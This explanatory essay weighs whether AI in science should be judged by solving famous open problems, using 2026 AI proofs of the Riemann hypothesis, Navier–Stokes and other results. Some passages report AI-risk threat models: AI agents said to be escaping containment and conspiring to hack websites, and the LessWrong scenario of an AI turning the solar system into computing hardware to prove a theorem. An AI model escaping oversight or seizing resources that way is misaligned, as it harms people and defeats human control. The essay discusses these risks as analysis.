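# Should AI in science be judged by solving problems experts called impossible?

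## What experts mean when they call a problem impossible

Researchers have long measured progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving machines tasks that people find hard, such as chess, Go and mathematics contests. A more demanding standard is whether AI settles scientific questions that experts have failed to settle and do not expect to see settled soon. Until recently that standard was hypothetical. In 2026 AI systems settled several of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics, including two of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Some observers take these results as decisive evidence of how capable AI has become. Others reply that famous problems are the wrong measure, or that the evidence is weaker than it looks. They are partly arguing about different things, because experts have used "impossible"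 in at least four senses, and a success means something different in each.

### Open problems, formal proofs and milestones

An open problem is a precisely stated question that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has answered. Many open problems in mathematics are conjectures, which Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) defines as ideas that mathematicians believe to be true but have not yet proved or disproved. Proving a conjecture takes an argument that covers every case, but a single counterexample is enough to disprove it.

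The best-known conjecture was the Riemann hypothesis, which the German mathematician Bernhard Riemann put forward in 1859. It concerns the prime numbers (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and so on). Primes become rarer among larger numbers, and a formula predicts about how many there are up to any given number. According to the hypothesis, the actual count never differs from the prediction by much more than the square root of that number. Up to a trillion, for example, there are about 38 billion primes, and the prediction can be off by only about a million. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes the count as about what it would be if each number x had an independent probability of 1/ln(x) of being prime. Mathematicians relied on the hypothesis long before anyone could prove it. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann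 hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) mentions hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true."

A proof is a chain of logical steps that ends at the claim. Mathematicians normally write proofs for one another, and a long one can take months of explaining before experts trust it, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that a computer generally does the checking. The programming language mathematicians most often use for this is Lean, according to Mitchell Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*. The software that checks their code is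 also called Lean. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they meant to prove.

An achievement becomes a milestone when people treat it as evidence of how capable AI systems are, apart from its value in itself. When AI models did well at the 2025 Olympiad for high-school students, observers learned about the models' abilities but no new mathematics, since the organizers already had the answers. In May 2026 the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt described a new geometry result as the first by an AI working autonomously that he found "exciting in itself," and not merely as a sign of things to come. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes him alongside Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, who called the same result "a milestone in AI mathematics." The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement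 on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) uses the broader phrase "a milestone in the history of mathematics," partly because of how mathematicians and AI models had worked together.

### Results from July 2025 to late 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* places the tipping point in the summer of 2025. Some of the main results since then:

- July 2025: Several AI models solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score.
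- February 2026: In a challenge called First Proof, AI models solve more than half of ten research-level questions, Quanta Magazine reports.
- May 2026: A model at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry.
- July 19, 2026: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, uses its model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.
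- August 2026: Claude fails to prove the Riemann hypothesis but finds a related result along the way, according to Anthropic.
- August 23, 2026: Alpöge announces that the six-dimensional sphere has a "complex structure," in a paper that he wrote using Claude and that Quanta Magazine puts at nearly 100 pages.
- September 8, 2026: OpenAI announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, a Millennium Prize Problem.
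- October 2026: OpenAI releases hundreds of papers at once; Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counts 372, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) later counts 722.
- October 2026: AI proves a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which by Aaronson's account already has most of its consequences for number theory.
- November 20, 2026: Alpöge releases a proof of the full hypothesis, which he found with Claude; the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it a day later.
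- November 20, 2026: Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announce a stronger Navier–Stokes result, as Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports.
- November 23, 2026: Anthropic and then OpenAI release proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture in theoretical computer science.

### Four senses of "impossible"

Some tasks are impossible because somebody has proved that nobody can do them. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no construction with straightedge and compass alone can divide every angle into three equal parts. If an AI system appeared to do it, the right conclusion would be that the system or its checker had made a mistake. Bugs in the core of the proof-checking program Lean, Aaronson notes, have in the past allowed "proofs" that 0 = 1, and nobody took them as evidence that arithmetic was wrong.

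An AI system can prove that a task is impossible, and VP ≠ VNP is an example. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number computed from an n-by-n table by adding and multiplying its entries. Computing the determinant, a close relative, takes a number of operations that grows only as a polynomial in n. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent cannot be computed this efficiently. The two proofs that Aaronson (2026) summarizes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* establish that the number of operations must grow faster than any polynomial, though the bounds remain far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method. No one can compute the permanent in polynomially many operations, but proving this was an open problem like any other.

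"Impossible" can also mean that experts expected the opposite answer. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Erdős found that a grid with carefully chosen finer spacing does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement improves on it by much. OpenAI says this has been the prevailing belief ever since. But its model produced an infinite family of better arrangements by building a lattice in a higher dimension and projecting it onto the plane.

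Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* says the answer took so long to find because most experts agreed with Erdős and put more effort into proving him right than into looking for a counterexample. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, one of nine outside mathematicians who wrote a companion paper, thinks the same group would have found one had they spent the same time searching. Nobody can test that claim now. If Wood is right, the result is better evidence that experts neglected the search than that the AI's search was superhuman. Erdős himself treated the question as open. According to Smithsonian magazine, he offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or a disproof, and raised the sum to $500 around 1995.

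The Jacobian conjecture is a less clear example, because it is hard to say how much its refutation surprised experts. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions that move points in space to other points. It states that if such a function is reversible near every point, then it is reversible as a whole. Alpöge's counterexample, in three dimensions, is reversible near every point but sends three different points to the same place. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions. New Scientist, in a passage reproduced by Human Progress, wrote that academics had spent decades trying to prove the conjecture true. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, reports instead that mathematicians were divided, but his source is Claude, which in the same answer denied that anyone had found a counterexample. Neither source is a survey of expert opinion.

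Expectations also shift while a problem stays open. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem is whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid's speed becomes infinite. "Ten years ago, nobody believed there was a singularity," the Madrid mathematician Diego Córdoba said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Opinion had begun to change with a 2013 result on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. By the time OpenAI announced a singularity, many mathematicians had recently come to suspect one, according to Aaronson's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026).

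Yates remembers the Riemann hypothesis as a statement "that everyone believed was true, yet nobody could prove." Experts who call such a problem impossible mean that existing methods cannot solve it. They can be wrong because somebody invents a new method, or because an old one was good enough all along. The unit distance disproof is an example of the second case. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues trace its crucial ideas to earlier human work, at least in retrospect. Navier–Stokes falls between the two cases. Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already worked out how to combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one with a singularity. Their construction did not meet the prize conditions because the outside force it applied to the fluid was not smooth, and OpenAI's agents supplied that missing step.

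A problem with a short answer can still be hard. Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a social media post and takes only a brief calculation to check, but it was hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) counts 1,299 coefficients that had to cancel, while a general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 that can be chosen freely. He concludes that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find it.

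Finally, experts have called some problems out of reach for machines, whether or not people could solve them. In its May report on the unit distance result, Scientific American described groundbreaking new ideas as "beyond the reach of current LLMs" (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots). In July Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that AI could not yet write a delicate 150-page proof. He said that such a proof takes hundreds of steps and that language models tend to fill gaps with plausible-sounding text. Seven weeks later OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes solution, which ran to 166 pages and came with a formal check in Lean. Buzzard's description of the models may well have been accurate in July, but it did not stay accurate for long, and he had said only that AI could not write such a proof yet.

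### From "impossible" to "not for decades"

Only a proof of impossibility is permanent. Experts who expect the opposite answer, or who consider a problem out of reach of people or of machines, are making a forecast, which can fail without contradicting any mathematics. Most of them seem to know this, because they tend to give timescales. Neuroskeptic (2026), in *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, recalls experts discussing, only weeks before the proof, whether AI might be ready for the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. Aaronson relates that a fellow guest at a dinner the night before the announcement suggested "several more years." In *On being wrong about AI*, he quotes his own earlier, more general prediction that human-level AI "might take thousands of years," which he had considered an admission of uncertainty. He now thinks he demanded evidence only from people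 who predicted dramatic change, not from those who predicted its absence.

Taken literally, a standard of "problems experts called impossible" applies to very little, because either the problem is impossible and no system will solve it, or the experts said something milder. A usable standard would credit AI for settling problems that identifiable experts, on a known date, expected to stay open for a stated time. It would also record what the experts were pessimistic about, since an expert who expected the wrong answer made a different error from one who underestimated machines. And it would give weight to problems that somebody picked as a test before anyone knew whether AI would solve them.

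By this wording, the Riemann hypothesis is the clearest case of 2026. Forecasters had predicted when it would be solved, and *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calling it the challenge that people most often named in advance as a warning sign. The unit distance conjecture qualifies mainly because the answer went against what experts expected. For the Jacobian conjecture, there is too little record of what experts expected to say much either way.

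Even with better wording, people disagree about whether AI should be judged by the problems it solves. Aaronson thinks famous unsolved problems are a fair test because skeptics twenty years ago would have accepted such results as the sign that something enormous had begun. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight they can share, so AI should earn credit for the understanding it provides and not for the bare answer. Neuroskeptic suggests judging AI by how broadly it helps science, because a lack of mathematical proofs almost never holds back biology or the social sciences, and a system that excels at proofs may still do little for most scientific work.

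## The case for judging AI by famous unsolved problems

The case for judging AI by famous unsolved problems rests on both honesty and evidence. Aaronson mainly argues that honesty requires people to change their minds now if they once said that AI solving such a problem would change them. Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, is the chief proponent of the argument from evidence. On this argument, whatever anyone said before, a success on a problem that observers singled out long in advance is better evidence than a success that a company chose to show them afterwards.

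### Aaronson's twenty-year test

Aaronson posted *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* a week after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. He begins by recalling that around 2006, he and many other computer scientists thought it wildly implausible that a superintelligent machine would emerge from some hacker's basement and take over the world without notice. If one were coming, they said, there would be warning signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment and conspiring to hack websites, and AI solving major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Prize Problems. They said that would be the time to panic. Aaronson believes his most skeptical colleagues would gladly have endorsed this view.

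His test is to imagine sending the news of late summer 2026 back to 2006 and ask whether he would have agreed then that it looked like the beginning of a "Singularity," the point at which machines improve so fast that human life changes beyond recognition. He says he absolutely would have, and that he can't take that answer back now.

The twenty years matter because people get used to AI. When Aaronson told his nine-year-old son in November about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the boy replied that he was not even surprised at this point. An observer in 2006 was not yet used to AI, and could not have adjusted the standard to whatever AI later turned out to be bad at. But that observer also knew less, and may have been wrong to expect that only a generally intelligent machine would solve a Millennium problem. The test cannot correct that mistake.

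The test also covers more than mathematics. The skeptics Aaronson remembers were waiting for runaway agents as well as proofs, and he thinks both have arrived. We cannot tell from his answer whether a mathematical result alone would have persuaded them.

In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects most to a pattern of argument he calls a "neverending shell game." When AI does something dramatic, the skeptic says that of course it can and nobody ever denied it, although the skeptic did, and then names a further feat that would really count. When AI achieves that too, the exchange starts again. This is usually called moving the goalposts, which means replacing a criterion with a harder one after AI has met it, without admitting that it met the old one. Häggström gives an example from less than a week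 after the Riemann proof, when a fellow researcher told him that no AI has ever come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis because AI is incapable of genuine creativity. Häggström does not mention whether this colleague had ever treated solving the hypothesis as the standard. If not, the example may not be a case of moving the goalposts.

Aaronson writes that believing the warnings about AI used to require accepting arguments and extrapolations, but now the front-page news is enough. He calls believing them now "the epistemic bare minimum." He does not think AI has already changed everything.

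### Yudkowsky's warning sign

In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky says that over three decades the Riemann hypothesis had been the one mathematical result people named in advance as the "coal mine canary", an early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

Naming the problem in advance guards against selection effects, the distortions that arise when people see only the successes. In April 2026 Quanta Magazine quoted Tao's view that AI models were very good at searching long lists of problems for easy ones, and that their successes were scattered among a much larger number of unreported failures. A full count looks less dramatic than a list of successes. When the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues ran AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, on 67 problems, it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the rest.

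Yudkowsky concedes that before November one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis rules out that explanation, because people had chosen it long before anyone knew how an AI would do on it. A week before the proof, the forecasting site Metaculus still put the solution in 2035, so people had not chosen it because it looked close to being solved. Success on a problem chosen in advance is stronger evidence than success on one nobody had mentioned, though how much stronger depends on how many other problems AI tried. People had also named P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, and it is still open.

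Yudkowsky also claims that the methods behind the proof should generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test." The reasoning is that an AI system can learn by trial and error wherever its attempts can be checked reliably, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Yudkowsky thinks this applies to building better AI too, which is why the proof alarms him. He compares it to a private company announcing that it has produced a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons-grade uranium is 90 percent enriched, so the stock is not immediately deadly, but the same process may soon enrich uranium further.

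### Who named the problems beforehand

Both arguments face the objection that almost nobody had agreed to the test in writing. Aaronson relies on his memory of what skeptics in his own circle said in 2006 and cites no documents, and memory is unreliable on this point. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) says he planned to cite a 2019 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander for an early mention of the Riemann hypothesis as a test of AI, but on checking found that Alexander had written about P versus NP.

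Alexander's essay concerned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that could not count past five without making mistakes. A machine learning researcher had written to him that the model was merely a "brute-force statistical pattern matcher." In the essay's opening, reproduced in SSC Podcast (2019), Alexander replies that people also blend their experience into new combinations, and that they differ from GPT-2 in how finely they do it. Later he imagines three prompts. He guesses that GPT-2 would get one plus one right, because the question probably appears in its training data, but would fail at 4,008 plus 2,006. He predicts that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would detect the pattern and succeed. The last prompt, "P != NP," goes to a model with near-infinite data and computing power.

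Häggström calls the passage prescient, and it did foresee where larger models might lead. But it is too vague to use as a test, because the thought experiment has no date and nobody can say when a model's resources have become "near-infinite."

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), came closer to stating one, because he named a specific problem and said what would follow if AI solved it. He told a Scientific American reporter that he would not care to meet an AI capable of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and that in that case mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems." But this was a quip, and he did not say what he would do or believe differently. Häggström dates the remark to 2024. The reporter recalls it without a date in an article about the proof itself, excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims to Prove Riemann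 Hypothesis* (2026). Sutherland later compiled and checked Alpöge's code himself, and put the chance of an error at "approximately zero."

Yudkowsky had also named the problem. *Riemann is Good News For Alignment* (Snider, 2026) links to a December 2024 post in which, according to Snider, Yudkowsky called solving it a dangerous threshold. The post appeared nearly two years before the proof, well short of three decades.

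Older writing on AI risk does mention the Riemann hypothesis, but as a goal given to an AI rather than as a warning sign. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, describes a scenario in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. The entry tentatively traces the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Williams notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used a version of it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In these stories the danger comes from a machine that pursues a harmless goal without restraint, and any other goal that demands a lot of computation would have worked. The stories show that the problem was a byword for difficulty, as does the title of Skuse's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, an article about mathematicians and AI from some years before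 the proof. Nobody seems to have counted how often people named the hypothesis as a warning sign compared with other problems, so Yudkowsky's "most often" is an impression.

The list includes fewer skeptics. According to Häggström, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee in September 2024 of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the hypothesis. That is a view about what AI can do, and it doesn't commit Marcus to any position on what a solution would mean. The psychologist Steven Pinker had rejected this kind of test in advance. He debated Aaronson on Aaronson's blog, Shtetl-Optimized, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. Pinker admitted that such systems had refuted his intuitions about what a large network can do, but he denied that this put them on a path to "omniscience and omnipotence." Because he took this position before the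 proofs, he would not be moving the goalposts by repeating it now.

Some people used the Riemann hypothesis as a measure of AI while AI was still failing to solve it. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, from the summer of 2026, rated AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians." It listed Claude's unsuccessful attempt on the hypothesis among recent results that it said illustrated both the abilities and the limitations of AI. Anyone who counted that failure against AI should also count the later success in its favor.

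Others have forecast who will solve the hypothesis or when, which is different from judging what a solution would show. At a seminar in September 2025, a questioner asked Häggström whether a human or an AI would solve it, and he picked AI. A reader of Aaronson's blog says he bet another reader a penny that somebody would settle it by the end of 2027.

The objection is right about the skeptics. Before the proof, Yudkowsky and Sutherland said that an AI able to prove the hypothesis would be alarming, and Yudkowsky was already alarmed. This weakens the argument from honesty, because Aaronson can hold himself to what he used to say but cannot hold other people to views he remembers them having. It weakens the argument from evidence much less, because that argument only requires that somebody picked the problem before knowing the outcome, whether or not skeptics agreed to the choice.

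### What makes a problem a good test

The first advantage of a famous problem is that it was fixed beforehand. The Riemann hypothesis and the Millennium Prize Problems are older than today's language models, so nobody could have worded them to suit one. A precise statement also limits later argument about whether the AI succeeded. The Navier–Stokes prize rules, for example, allowed a smooth outside force on the fluid from the start. This matters because the case with no outside force was still unresolved when OpenAI announced its solution, as Aaronson points out, and a critic might have felt that OpenAI had solved the easier half. The research group Epoch AI has extended the idea to a whole benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, made up of research questions that were unsolved when it chose them.

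Second, capable researchers should have tried and failed. Without that record, an unsolved problem may just be one that nobody cared about. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that by the start of 2026, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman solved it in 2003. The Riemann hypothesis had occupied mathematicians for much longer. David Hilbert reportedly said that if he woke after a thousand years, he would first ask whether anyone had proved it.

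The reason for their failure also matters. In a March 2026 interview quoted by Williams, Tao said that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are "pretty sure" that a proof requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If they are right, an AI that proves it has done more than search through known techniques. Early reactions fit this expectation. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile told Scientific American that the proof, if correct and understood, completes a dictionary between branches of mathematics that had been only partly connected. But Williams thinks the proof is still too long and rough for anyone to say whether its ideas will be useful elsewhere.

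A skeptic can also argue that if AI solved the problem sooner than expected, the problem may have been easier than the record of failure suggested. The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares, whom Häggström quotes, accepts this but is not reassured. He replies that if even the Riemann hypothesis was easier than people thought, finding radically more efficient AI algorithms may also be easier than they think. The skeptic's explanation therefore does not make the result harmless, although Soares's reply gives no independent reason to think that better algorithms are within reach.

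The mathematician Alessandro Masullo had also been working on a proof, without AI, and had shown a draft to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. The draft runs to some 940 pages and contains omissions and apparent errors, according to the Washington Post report that Slashdot excerpts. If Masullo can repair it, then people could have solved the problem in 2026 without AI. The AI's result would still be remarkable, but it would have matched the best human effort and finished sooner, rather than done something people could not.

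Third, the AI must not be able to recall the answer from its training data. Recall is a constant worry with exam questions, because somebody has usually written down the solutions. It is much less of a worry with unsolved problems, which have no complete answer to copy, but useful steps may still exist in private. *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a LessWrong thread that began that year and has continued since, relays such a worry about Navier–Stokes. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent a year on the problem and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions or had access to them. If it had, the test would have measured something closer to the ability to finish other people's work.

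Finally, other people must be able to check the answer. If an AI system writes an impressive essay on consciousness, experts will disagree about whether it is any good, but they need not disagree about a formal proof. Alpöge's argument would fill about 60,000 pages in ordinary language, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, yet the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a day. Checking does not require an expert. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) describes downloading all the formal proofs in OpenAI's October release and checking that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Aaronson observed that mathematicians had not yet had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed.

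### From mathematics to other work

The position matters outside mathematics because its holders believe that an AI able to solve these problems can do, or will soon be able to do, many other difficult things. The 2026 results partly support this, since they extend well beyond number theory into geometry, fluid dynamics and the theory of computation. On November 23, for instance, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows in direct proportion to the size of the network. Earlier methods either relied on random choices or took very slightly longer, and finding one that avoided both had been an open problem for decades. In a passage that Aaronson quotes, the three say that AI generated the main ideas "entirely," and that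 they then verified and simplified the argument.

All of this is still mathematics, or close to it. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results in the October release. He reasonably expects some uses to follow once people understand the new ideas, as has happened with earlier mathematics.

The larger claim, that AI will soon be able to improve AI, holds only if success in mathematics comes from methods that work wherever results are testable, AI research is testable in the relevant sense, and the gains are large enough for each generation of AI to speed up work on the next. Häggström thinks this process could begin within months because mathematical ability has much in common with the skills that AI research requires. He sees the same overlap with software engineering and cybersecurity, where AI has also advanced quickly over the past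 year.

The middle step looks the most doubtful. Some AI research is easy to score. A new training method, for example, either reaches a given level of performance with less computing power or does not. But a full-scale test can mean paying for an entire training run, whereas a model can run many attempted proofs through a checker at little cost. Other parts of the work have no such score, such as deciding which question deserves a year of effort or judging how a system will behave in untested situations. Yudkowsky's phrase "anything you can definitely test" covers the research that is easy to score but doesn't specify how much of AI research that is.

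Others doubt that the ability carries over to ordinary work. Williams imagines a world in which AI can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. Before the proof, Grant Sanderson, who makes popular videos about mathematics, suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that the solution might come from an unexpected link between distant fields. His example was a number theorist who showed the physicist Freeman Dyson a formula about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Finding such a link seemed to him "pretty distinct" from getting good at white-collar work.

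People who expect AI's leap in mathematics to be repeated in AI research still disagree about whether the proof makes AI more dangerous. Snider agrees that models capable of such leaps in mathematics will soon make them in AI research. But he considers it lucky that superhuman research ability arrived before AI could act independently in the wider world, because researchers may now be able to use that ability to make AI safer. One reader replied that this is good news only if making AI safe is about as hard as proving the Riemann hypothesis, and that it may be considerably harder.

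## The case for judging AI by the understanding it gives

Alpöge's proof establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but mathematicians cannot yet explain why it is. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." People who think science aims at understanding can accept the proof as correct and still consider it a lesser achievement than its fame suggests, because an answer nobody can follow teaches people very little.

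Many mathematicians share at least part of this view. The Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, a set of guidelines from June 2026, lists "certainty and understanding" as the two purposes of proof. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) quotes this phrase and adds that 25 Fields medalists expressed a similar concern in an open letter.

### What a proof is for

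De Toffoli and Duede begin by contrasting mathematics with the empirical sciences. A proof can transmit certainty, so it settles disagreements in a way that experimental evidence cannot. It also gives people a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. Mathematicians rely on colleagues for results outside their own areas, but in principle any of them could check the proof on their own.

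The two philosophers add that a proof can do this only if it is intelligible, so that experts can grasp its ideas, and shareable, so that they can pass those ideas on. For most of history nobody had to ask for either quality, because a mathematician could not prove a new theorem without understanding why it was true.

Ordinary proofs skip steps, rely on background knowledge and often contain small mistakes. On the usual account, they still establish their conclusions because somebody could, in principle, write out every step. A computer could then check the result, called a formal proof, without understanding it, so many people regard formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs should make mathematicians reconsider that ideal. A formal proof can now exist without an intelligible one, so mathematicians have to decide which they want.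 If a proof has to give people insight, what Alpöge released is not a proof.

The argument is weakest on the point about taking people's word. People can run a formal proof through a checker themselves, as Sutherland did with Alpöge's. They must still trust the software and, as *Prove2Me* (2026) points out, confirm the wording of the formal statement. But trusting your own attention over hundreds of pages of a human proof is not much safer. If the only purpose of proof were certainty, a formal proof would do at least as well as an intelligible one.

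The case therefore has to rest on understanding, where it is stronger. Mathematicians who learn a new method can try it on other problems, but learning only that a conjecture is true settles just that conjecture and whatever depends on it. Still, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would establish hundreds of other results even if no one could follow it, so the phrase "empty triumph" in the essay's title goes too far.

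One could also accept the whole argument and still take the proof as strong evidence of what AI can do, because how hard a proof is to find does not depend on whether people can follow it afterwards. De Toffoli and Duede judge what AI has given to mathematics, while Aaronson and Yudkowsky judge what it can do.

### Digesting machine proofs

Understanding can also come after a result is first proved. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in summer 2026, from which McBurnett quotes, Tao urged mathematicians to care less about who proves a result first and more about "proof digestion," the work of explaining, refereeing and improving a proof. He said the most valuable outcome is for a result to be "given its right proof rather than its first proof."

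Mathematicians took only days to understand Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It consisted of three formulas whose terms canceled for no visible reason. By July 21 other mathematicians had explained it geometrically, and Tao had reworked their explanation to start from the multiplication of polynomials. The cubic (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3), for example, is a linear polynomial times a quadratic one, and there are three ways to split it, depending on which factor is the linear one. A function that multiplies linear polynomials by quadratic ones therefore sends three pairs to the same cubic, so it is not reversible as a whole. Near any given pair, however, it is reversible, as long as the two polynomials have no root in common and a rule fixes their scale. A small change to the cubic moves its roots only a little, so it stays clear which root came from the linear polynomial.

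A counterexample needs exactly this combination. The remaining difficulty is that the conjecture concerns ordinary space, while the pairs of polynomials form a more complicated space. Tao shows by calculation that a well-chosen slice of that space is equivalent to three-dimensional space, though he says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for this.

Someone who remembers only the idea of splitting a cubic now has a good chance of rebuilding the counterexample, and being able to rebuild a result from its idea is a practical sign of understanding it. Explanations that start from the formulas have accounted for less. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains which terms appear but not their coefficients.

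The Riemann proof is far longer, but people have begun to make sense of it too. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide by a group of readers, divides the argument into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps. The steps concern the zeta function, whose nontrivial zeros determine how far the count of primes strays from its predicted value. The hypothesis is that all these zeros lie on one particular line.

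1. Number theory puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the primes, across long stretches of numbers.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push such a sum over the limit, so there are none.
3. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros to the left.

According to the guide, the hard part is establishing the limit, which draws on several advanced areas of number theory, and mathematicians understand the rest well. This narrows down what they still have to explain without explaining it.

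The proof has also become much shorter. On November 25 a version appeared with 76,000 lines of Lean, down from 17 million in the original. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that computer checks confirmed this version too. People can at least hope to read a proof of that length, though it isn't necessarily clearer.

There is reason to doubt that explanations will keep up with new proofs. *An Alternative Approach to Formal Mathematics that Focuses on Communication and Accessibility* (2026) distinguishes explaining a formal proof from translating it into ordinary language, which software can do fairly easily. A translation spells out the same steps and is no more enlightening than the original. An explanation has to suit the mathematical context and the audience, and the paper predicts that this will be much harder to automate than formal proof.

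Part of the trouble may be the style of AI proofs. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* reports that AI tends to build proofs from explicit sequences of operations instead of relying on higher-level results. Training on human-written proofs, or rewarding models for citing established theorems, might help, but researchers don't yet know whether it does.

Some AI proofs are already easy to follow. Physics World describes one that solved an Erdős problem mathematicians had worked on for 60 years, always starting from Erdős's own framing in terms of probability. A language model found a correct proof by a different route, in less than a page. Judged by the understanding it gives, that may be a better result than the Riemann proof, although the problem was much less famous.

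### Whether a discoverer has to understand

Some philosophers object instead that AI cannot make discoveries because it does not itself understand what it finds. Duede rejects this, despite his criticism of the Riemann proof. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, he and Friedman examine three abilities that philosophers have considered necessary for discovery: competence in the field, insight into one's own competence, and general knowledge of the subject. They conclude that these are common features of human discovery but not requirements for discovery in general.

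Duede and Friedman's main example is Jocelyn Bell Burnell, who in 1967 was a second-year doctoral student monitoring a new radio telescope. She noticed that the recordings from one patch of sky contained regular bursts, which she called "scruff" and could not explain. Antony Hewish and others worked out that the source was a new kind of object, a pulsar, but Duede and Friedman say it would be absurd to deny that Bell Burnell discovered it. In their view, a discoverer either reveals a gap in knowledge, as she did, or bridges a known one.

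Duede and Friedman think an AI system has already bridged one, in a problem called online bin packing. The task is to put items of different sizes into as few containers as possible, one at a time, without knowing what comes next. One standard rule puts each item in the container where it will leave the least space. Researchers had a language model write new rules as short programs, scored each on test cases, and gave the best ones back to the model to improve, over about a million rounds. The final rule packs tightly but avoids leaving gaps too small to use. Duede and Friedman credit the system with the discovery even though no part of it had a general understanding of mathematics.

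Their distinction between discoverers and tools is less convincing. They say a calculator is not a discoverer because it only speeds up the search for solutions that people could already reach in principle. But people could also, in principle, have written and tested a million packing rules.

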